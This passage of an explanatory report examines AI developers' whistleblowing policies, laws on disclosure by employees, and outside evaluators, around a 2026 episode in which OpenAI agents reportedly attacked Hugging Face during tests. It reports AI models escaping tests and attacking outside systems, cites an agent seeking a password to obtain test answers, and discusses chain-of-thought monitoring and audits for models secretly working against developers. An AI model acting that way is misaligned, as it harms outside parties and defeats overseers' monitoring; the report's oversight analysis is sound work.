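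AI developers could use something similar. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. A shared collection of near misses might have made OpenAI's responders take the message board more seriously, if the other companies had noticed their own incidents in time.

The third practice is independent review. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but doesn't run or regulate airlines, so it can criticise both the airlines and their regulator. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models behaved in the attack. That was a considerable step, but OpenAI kept the review of its response to early signals in-house. An outsider with access to the staff could find out whom the May team told and why the warning went no further.

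These comparisons have limits. Engineers know how a reactor or an airliner should behave, so they can tell when something is wrong, but each new AI model behaves somewhat differently from the last. A rule about immediate physical danger also gives little guidance to a researcher who fears that a model will help criminals next year. Nuclear plants and airlines have regulators who can shut them down, and pilots would have less reason to trust a reporting system that their employer ran alone. Stopping is easier for AI companies, though, because they can halt a test at any moment and nobody can halt a plane in flight.

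### What the developers' policies promise

California law now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for serious safety concerns, but the companies' policies vary a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs, while Google, Meta and xAI have not published full policies on AI concerns.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Investigators gather documents and interview people. For a safety concern, such as weak monitoring or gaps in the launch process, OpenAI sets no deadline and promises no formal investigation. The Compliance team instead consults experts and checks whether "the right decision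 makers" have acted on enough information. The team can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

If the two employees had taken their complaint about monitoring to Compliance, the team could have found that senior executives were the right people to decide, had read the emails, and had chosen to go ahead. It could then have closed the matter without judging whether they chose well. It could also have sent the concern to the board, but the policy doesn't require that. An employee who can show that someone deliberately broke a rule therefore gets a better process than one who thinks the rule is too weak.

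OpenAI's Integrity Line, open since April 2024, lets staff exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The current policy puts Compliance in charge, which helps only if that team is independent enough to question the company's executives.

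Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, noted that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy when it first appeared. A second, unpublished policy covers breaches of law and other company rules. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It also dropped its promise to pause that month, which made going ahead with a dangerous model less likely to break the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who objected would therefore have less to report under the published policy.

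The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates reporting policies on 29 points, using evidence up to 3 June. The table combines its findings with the published policies. "None found" means that the Institute gave no credit for the feature, though a company might still have it in an unpublished document.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
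| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others who provide services; former staff in the EU | Staff and board members, apparently also research partners | Google staff and extended workforce | Staff and a broad range of others | Employees; details unpublished |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside service | No two-way channel found | Yes, in a planned AI procedure | None found |
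| Who handles AI concerns | Compliance, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Unpublished | Internal governance staff and two AI executives (planned) | Unpublished |
| Route round senior executives | Compliance may go to a board committee | None found | Yes, according to the Institute | None found | None found |
| Deadlines | For misconduct only | None found | Partial | None found | None found |
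| Published statistics | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Score out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three companies' scores are too close to rank them. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous messages, although OpenAI's policy promises them. Correcting that would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. But the Institute also gave OpenAI full marks for deadlines that apply only to misconduct, and removing those marks as well would lower the score to about 4.8. Google's score depends heavily on its own survey answers, which staff at other companies can't check against a public policy. According to the Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, so its very low score partly reflects secrecy.

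Meta's planned procedure for AI concerns would send every report to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Both executives would understand the problem quickly, but they might also have approved the decision the employee is complaining about. Automatically sending a copy to the board would be a simple precaution.

A written promise may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless it expressly says so, and that US employment contracts often leave managers free to dismiss staff. According to research it cites, over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. If most people report internally first, they would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting outside were equally risky, so the figure alone does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

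### Hearing back

None of the companies earned any points for measuring how well its reporting system works. Some other large firms, including Microsoft and Siemens, publish yearly figures on reports from staff. A count alone wouldn't reveal much, since five reports in a year could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff don't trust the hotline. More useful figures would show how many reports led to a change, how long they took to handle, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies. Figures like these would let them judge a policy by its results instead of relying on a promise.

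OpenAI promises to tell an employee who raises a safety concern when its review has ended, but not necessarily what it decided or why. Employees who get no useful answer may then take the concern outside the company. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people for information about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of those it paid had first tried to raise the problem internally. This suggests that most people who take a warning to a regulator have already given their employer a chance to act, but it doesn't measure how often internal channels fail, because it leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem.

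## Contracts and laws that govern disclosure outside the company

An employee who gets no useful answer from her managers about a concern may want to report it outside the company. Her contract restricts what she can reveal, but the law limits when the company can enforce that contract or punish her for speaking.

Confidentiality clauses cover information. An employee breaks one if she tells a friend that a hacking test ran without a monitor. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, also covers opinions, so it can stop her from calling her employer careless even if she reveals nothing confidential. Unsold equity makes both harder to break. Frontier developers pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, or become theirs, over several years. While the company is private, an employee can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so she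 may depend on its goodwill long after she leaves.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or signed it and later broke it. The agreement that Kelsey Piper of Vox saw barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Companies often pay departing staff extra for such a promise, but OpenAI put at risk pay that its staff had already earned.

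Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also said that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. He had reportedly signed some of the documents that contained it, though he could have done so without reading every clause. It matters little that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because people who keep quiet to protect their equity never find out whether the company would have taken it.

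On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI still controlled when people could sell their units, but said the following month that it would treat current and former staff alike in share sales. Confidentiality terms still applied, so a former tester who had been released could call OpenAI reckless but couldn't publish her test results.

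### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud against investors. A letter dated 1 July was written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for whistleblowing. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that the letter also asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to comply with the rules.

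An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The OpenAI whistleblowers therefore had a serious legal argument if the company's contracts contained the terms they alleged.

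Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" to regulators. The SEC doesn't normally confirm its investigations, and the allegations remain unproven. Even if the SEC upheld them, its rule would protect only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would not help an employee who wanted to talk to anyone else about a dangerous model.

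### What is known of current terms

Outsiders know little about the contracts now in force because they are usually confidential. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. The same year, Anthropic promised in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed. Both promises are useful, and the second part of Anthropic's addresses the most extreme feature of OpenAI's old agreement, a ban on revealing that the agreement existed.

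Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published comparable terms. Staff from Google DeepMind were among the 13 people who complained about broad confidentiality agreements in the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator relied on the non-disparagement terms of a 2017 Meta severance agreement to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company. She had worked on Facebook's relations with governments, so the case is little evidence of what Meta now asks of its AI researchers, but it does show that such clauses can be enforced.

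### A tester in California

Suppose a tester in San Francisco believes that her employer is running a powerful new model in hacking tests without adequate monitoring. No law clearly forbids it. She might tell her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a reporter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law on frontier developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a breach of the Act, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers this definition ambiguous. A tester who measures a model's hacking ability probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the servers and notices a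 catastrophic danger may not.

The Act's last amendments removed protection for contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. This particularly affects AI companies, which often hire outside specialists to attack their models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

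The tester must then have reasonable cause to believe that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act also requires that the harm come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

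An unmonitored hacking agent fits the second and third descriptions well, but the threshold of harm is hard to meet. If the tester had predicted exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm she predicted would have fallen far below the threshold. She would have to argue that the same lapse could plausibly lead to much greater harm. She wouldn't need proof, but a cautious lawyer might still advise her to keep quiet.

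According to FindLaw's text of the Act, if she meets these conditions, she can tell her manager, another covered employee with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The developer can't prevent this by contract or retaliate against her for it. The Act's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or reporters.

She may find it easier to report a breach of the company's own published rules. SB 53 requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If her employer promised in its framework to monitor such tests, failing to do so breaches the Act, and she can report that without predicting 50 deaths. Staff at a developer that makes vaguer promises therefore have less to report.

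The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Officers and directors, except any accused in a report, must see the reports and responses at least quarterly. These requirements go well beyond OpenAI's own policy on safety concerns, under which the company promises to say when a review has ended. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives had qualified and used such a channel, directors should have seen their complaint within three months.

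### Proving retaliation

A right to speak gives employees little protection if the company can fire them and give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

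SB 53 makes such disputes easier for the employee. She must show that her protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a judge to block the dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. But objections like the executive's would probably not qualify as warnings of a catastrophic risk, so the executive might have had to rely on another law.

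### The same worry in other places

According to LawAI, SB 53 protects only staff whose employment contracts come under California law. If the tester worked in New York, she would probably be safer. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception. New York's general labour law also covers reports of anything a worker reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. She could tell a supervisor or a public body, though she would usually have to try to alert her employer before going to the authorities. Former employees and independent contractors have the same protection.

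New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add safety duties for frontier developers, giving staff more possible violations to report. The state's older whistleblower law is what protects staff who report lawful but dangerous conduct. Illinois widened its general whistleblower law in 2025 to include substantial and specific dangers, so New York is no longer alone in offering this kind of protection.

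Google DeepMind is based in London, where British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. They can tell their employer and, under stricter conditions, a journalist.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act. The Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, which may be why OpenAI's reporting policy includes former workers only in the EU. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

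A tester in Dublin would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and the AI Act's broad wording makes these easier to show. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so inadequate monitoring could be a breach even though no article mentions monitors. Under the Directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a law also counts as a breach of it. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The European Commission expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, but the tester could not be sure that a court would apply the Act to an internal test.

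An employee in the EU could report directly to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool through which insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An employee in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

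Of the regimes covered here, only the Directive and Britain's law offer her some protection if she talks to a reporter. Under the Directive, she generally must have reported to the authorities first and received no adequate response within the deadline, usually three months. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach. The Directive gives outside evaluators no special status, although a company can appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel.

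### The proposed federal law

No US federal law protects private-sector staff who warn of a lawful but dangerous AI model. In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties proposed one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model, breaches of federal law, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

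This wording fits the tester's case well. If she has told her manager about the missing monitor and he has done nothing, she can point to both a danger and a failure to respond. She could go to a regulator, the Justice Department or a member of Congress, but the bill does not list evaluators or reporters among those she could tell. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

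Under the proposed federal protections, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year period for claims, but that limit applies to lawsuits. She would first have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under procedures borrowed from aviation law. She could sue if the department had not decided her case within 180 days. An employee who relied on the six-year period and missed the 90-day deadline could apparently lose her claim.

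The bill was still pending in November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But senators voted 50–46 in July to begin debating the defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

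Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but his bill has Democratic sponsors who could reintroduce it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also require developers to protect whistleblowers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it removed a state duty without creating an equivalent federal one, staff could have fewer violations to report, even if they kept the right to report them.

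### Securities law and a share listing

The tester might also have a case if her employer had misled investors, for example by telling them that it monitors every high-risk test when she knows that it doesn't. She could report possible fraud to the SEC even if the company were private. Federal law protects people who make such reports from retaliation and, unlike Grassley's bill, entitles them to 10–30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. A $20 million penalty would bring her between $2 million and $6 million, at least as much as Kokotajlo risked losing.

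A share listing would extend an employee's protection to reports made inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders. Google's parent company and Meta are already listed, and OpenAI is preparing to list. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its business and risks in formal documents, which gives staff more statements to compare with what they see at work.

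However, securities law protects investors from false statements and doesn't require a company to be careful. If the prospectus only warned that AI testing "may involve risks", the missing monitor wouldn't contradict it. The tester's protection would depend on what the company told its shareholders, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

The table applies each law to the tester's worry. "No" means that the law doesn't expressly protect her, not that it makes the conversation a crime.

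| Regime | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, on the same conditions | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after trying to alert her employer | No | No |
| EU Directive | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, including the AI Office | Only if it runs the company's channel | Sometimes, usually after the authorities fail to act |
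| Proposed US Act (not in force) | Yes | Yes, including Congress | No | No |
| US securities law | Yes, at a listed company that may have misled investors | Yes, the SEC | No | No |

### How far protection should go

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets. An attacker could learn where to look from a published account of which tests run without monitors, and anyone could misuse a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed. Competitors, including foreign ones, would pay a great deal for training methods that cost billions of dollars to develop. Staff also speak more freely in meetings when they don't expect to be quoted in a newspaper. And an employee can be wrong about a risk, since the tester, for example, may not know that another team is watching the model with a tool she has never seen.

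These are strong arguments against letting her publish whatever she likes, but much weaker ones against letting her talk to the government, which routinely handles secrets. A 2016 federal law already makes this distinction by protecting people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The tester suspects a danger but not a violation, so she can't safely rely on this protection.

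Secrecy does not explain why California excluded contractors. They already have the information, and protecting them would have let them take it to the attorney general, not to a rival. A wider law would probably bring more lawsuits, including some from people the company had dismissed for good reason, but California could have limited this problem with stricter rules of proof while still covering everyone who sees the danger.

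The recipient also has to understand the warning and be able to act on it. A prosecutor may not know whether a hacking test needs a monitor, and no federal agency clearly has the power to stop such a test inside a private company. An outside evaluator would understand the problem immediately. Protecting disclosures to evaluators would help a tester who raises a concern, as long as the evaluators guarded her employer's secrets as carefully as a regulator would. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and one that regularly passed on staff complaints might lose it.

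## Outside evaluators and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

When managers dismiss a tester's finding, she can do little except repeat it. If an outside evaluator gets the same result, managers can no longer treat it as one employee's opinion. The evaluator may also be free to publish the result or take it to the directors, which the tester's contract or position could prevent. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), writing that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

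Evaluators can do this only if staff share sensitive information with them. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, an internal team's draft review of that report, and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists similar material for a later report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

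The draft internal reviews are probably the most valuable items, because they let a safety team's doubts reach someone who doesn't work for the same executives. But a conversation detailed enough to help an evaluator can easily involve trade secrets, so staff need to know what their employer allows them to say. In autumn 2026, three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over those limits.

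### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang wanted AI models to keep reasoning in text that people can read. Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. If an agent writes that it will look for a password to get the answers to a test, a monitor can flag it. The monitor could not read that reasoning if the model did it only in its internal calculations.

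Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this view into a model's decisions. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In summer 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

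By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Companies could hardly reach an agreement without this sort of contact, and a developer that gave up the more opaque designs alone might fall behind. But the proposal concerned model architecture, a model's internal design, which developers guard very closely, so even an authorised conversation about it was risky for the employee.

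### The METR inquiry and the leak investigation

Korbak had his own reason to talk to Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate their behaviour. Glaese did not want outsiders to see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the logs.

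Korbak's worry was reasonable. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Korbak and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Then, on 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak.

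Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the Signal messages the three had exchanged with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The news became public on 1 October.

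OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected Greenblatt of leaking confidential information to The Information, which he denies. He has since been hired by METR, an evaluator that works with OpenAI.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety specialists. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with outside groups, according to thezvi.

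OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also claimed that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach.

| Matter | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
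|---|---|---|
| Signal | Staff did not have approval to use it, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| An executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang that this was why it dismissed her; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Sensitive information | All three broke the rules on handling it | They gave nothing confidential to anyone outside |
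| Explanation | OpenAI keeps most employment matters private | They never received a written account of what they had mishandled |
| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Balesni believes it was the real reason |

Both sides agree that the researchers had raised safety concerns, that some of them had talked to Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about whether anyone passed on sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing what the three shared, and the use of disappearing messages may have erased evidence that could have cleared them or supported OpenAI.

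Korbak's case shows how unclear the rules may have been. According to Associated Press (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Dismissal looks harsh if his only offence was using the wrong app, but most companies would consider it a serious offence if he used that app to describe an unreleased model's architecture.

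OpenAI's explanation is weakest in Wang's case. She says the company gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access but nobody did. OpenAI first cited policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but in its second statement, on 9 October, it mentioned only handling. The company may have objected to something Wang did with the email, though she denies sharing its contents, or it may just have worded the second statement loosely.

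Some circumstantial evidence suggests retaliation. All three were prominent critics, and OpenAI dismissed them together soon after a story that embarrassed it. Other evidence suggests the dismissals were not retaliation. OpenAI had put Korbak on the METR team despite his complaints, and he had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. Wang was one of almost 1,400 people who had signed a petition for slower AI development, which she guessed was 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. If OpenAI had dismissed her for signing, it would have had the same reason to dismiss many others.

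The two explanations are also compatible. The researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked with less troublesome employees. Many outsiders suspect something like this because of OpenAI's history. thezvi recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to the board. But his case can't establish what happened in this one.

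### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November.

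It is unclear whether OpenAI answered. Press reports on its evaluator programme in the week after the deadline mentioned no reply, but OpenAI could have replied privately. It had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called that reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted, and Casar complained in the October letter that the reply had also left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

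Casar and his colleagues also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI had disclosed six days earlier that it had resumed training. A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, but House committees, which Democrats will control from January, can issue subpoenas.

The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the term does not fit well. The researchers say they gave outsiders nothing confidential, in which case they disclosed no wrongdoing to them. If they did share confidential information, the law probably would not protect them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who knew of no law that covers disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. He withheld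 judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, and the letter made a similar claim. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers said staff had disagreed openly and, with the company's encouragement, consulted independent safety groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that anyone who worked closely with such groups "could be next, without being told why".

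This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance. Two former employees also criticised the dismissals, and one predicted that staff would be less willing to dissent. thezvi noted that current staff had not commented. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following legal advice or have agreed with OpenAI. The number of concerns staff raised before and after 1 October would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published it.

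Even if the dismissals were fair, they are likely to deter some contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what conduct led to them, so a cautious researcher who can't tell what to avoid might avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear without commenting on the three cases by publishing a short list of the channels staff may use and the subjects they must not discuss.

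### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company as evaluators. It gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits.

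METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is valuable because employees know in advance that they may speak.

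These generous terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had since become more open.

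Excluding model architecture could cause trouble because architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning appears in readable text, which was Korbak and Balesni's concern. METR can still test how closely a finished model's written reasoning matches its actions, but it may not learn that Anthropic is considering a design with less readable reasoning until the company has built it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

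OpenAI's terms for outsiders had been much stricter in the summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI escorted them on site and kept their work devices there, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

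In November OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different job. thezvi quotes them at length.

Apollo's assignment is the largest of those whose size is known. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for working secretly against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. That could amount to about 500 working days across the team, compared with at most 18 days on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

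METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey and wanted to study internal incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

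Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. In early 2027 it hopes to return for about eight weeks and receive information on how test results affect release decisions. No other known agreement gives an outsider that information. Goodfire's work looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's. It will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

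The table compares the published terms. "Not stated" means that the published accounts don't specify the term.

| Agreement | Systems | Internal messages | Talks with staff | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly as for its risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Not stated separately | Anthropic encourages them | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Yes, with no veto |
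| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | No Slack | Approved staff; others with OpenAI's involvement | Confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | Two reports |
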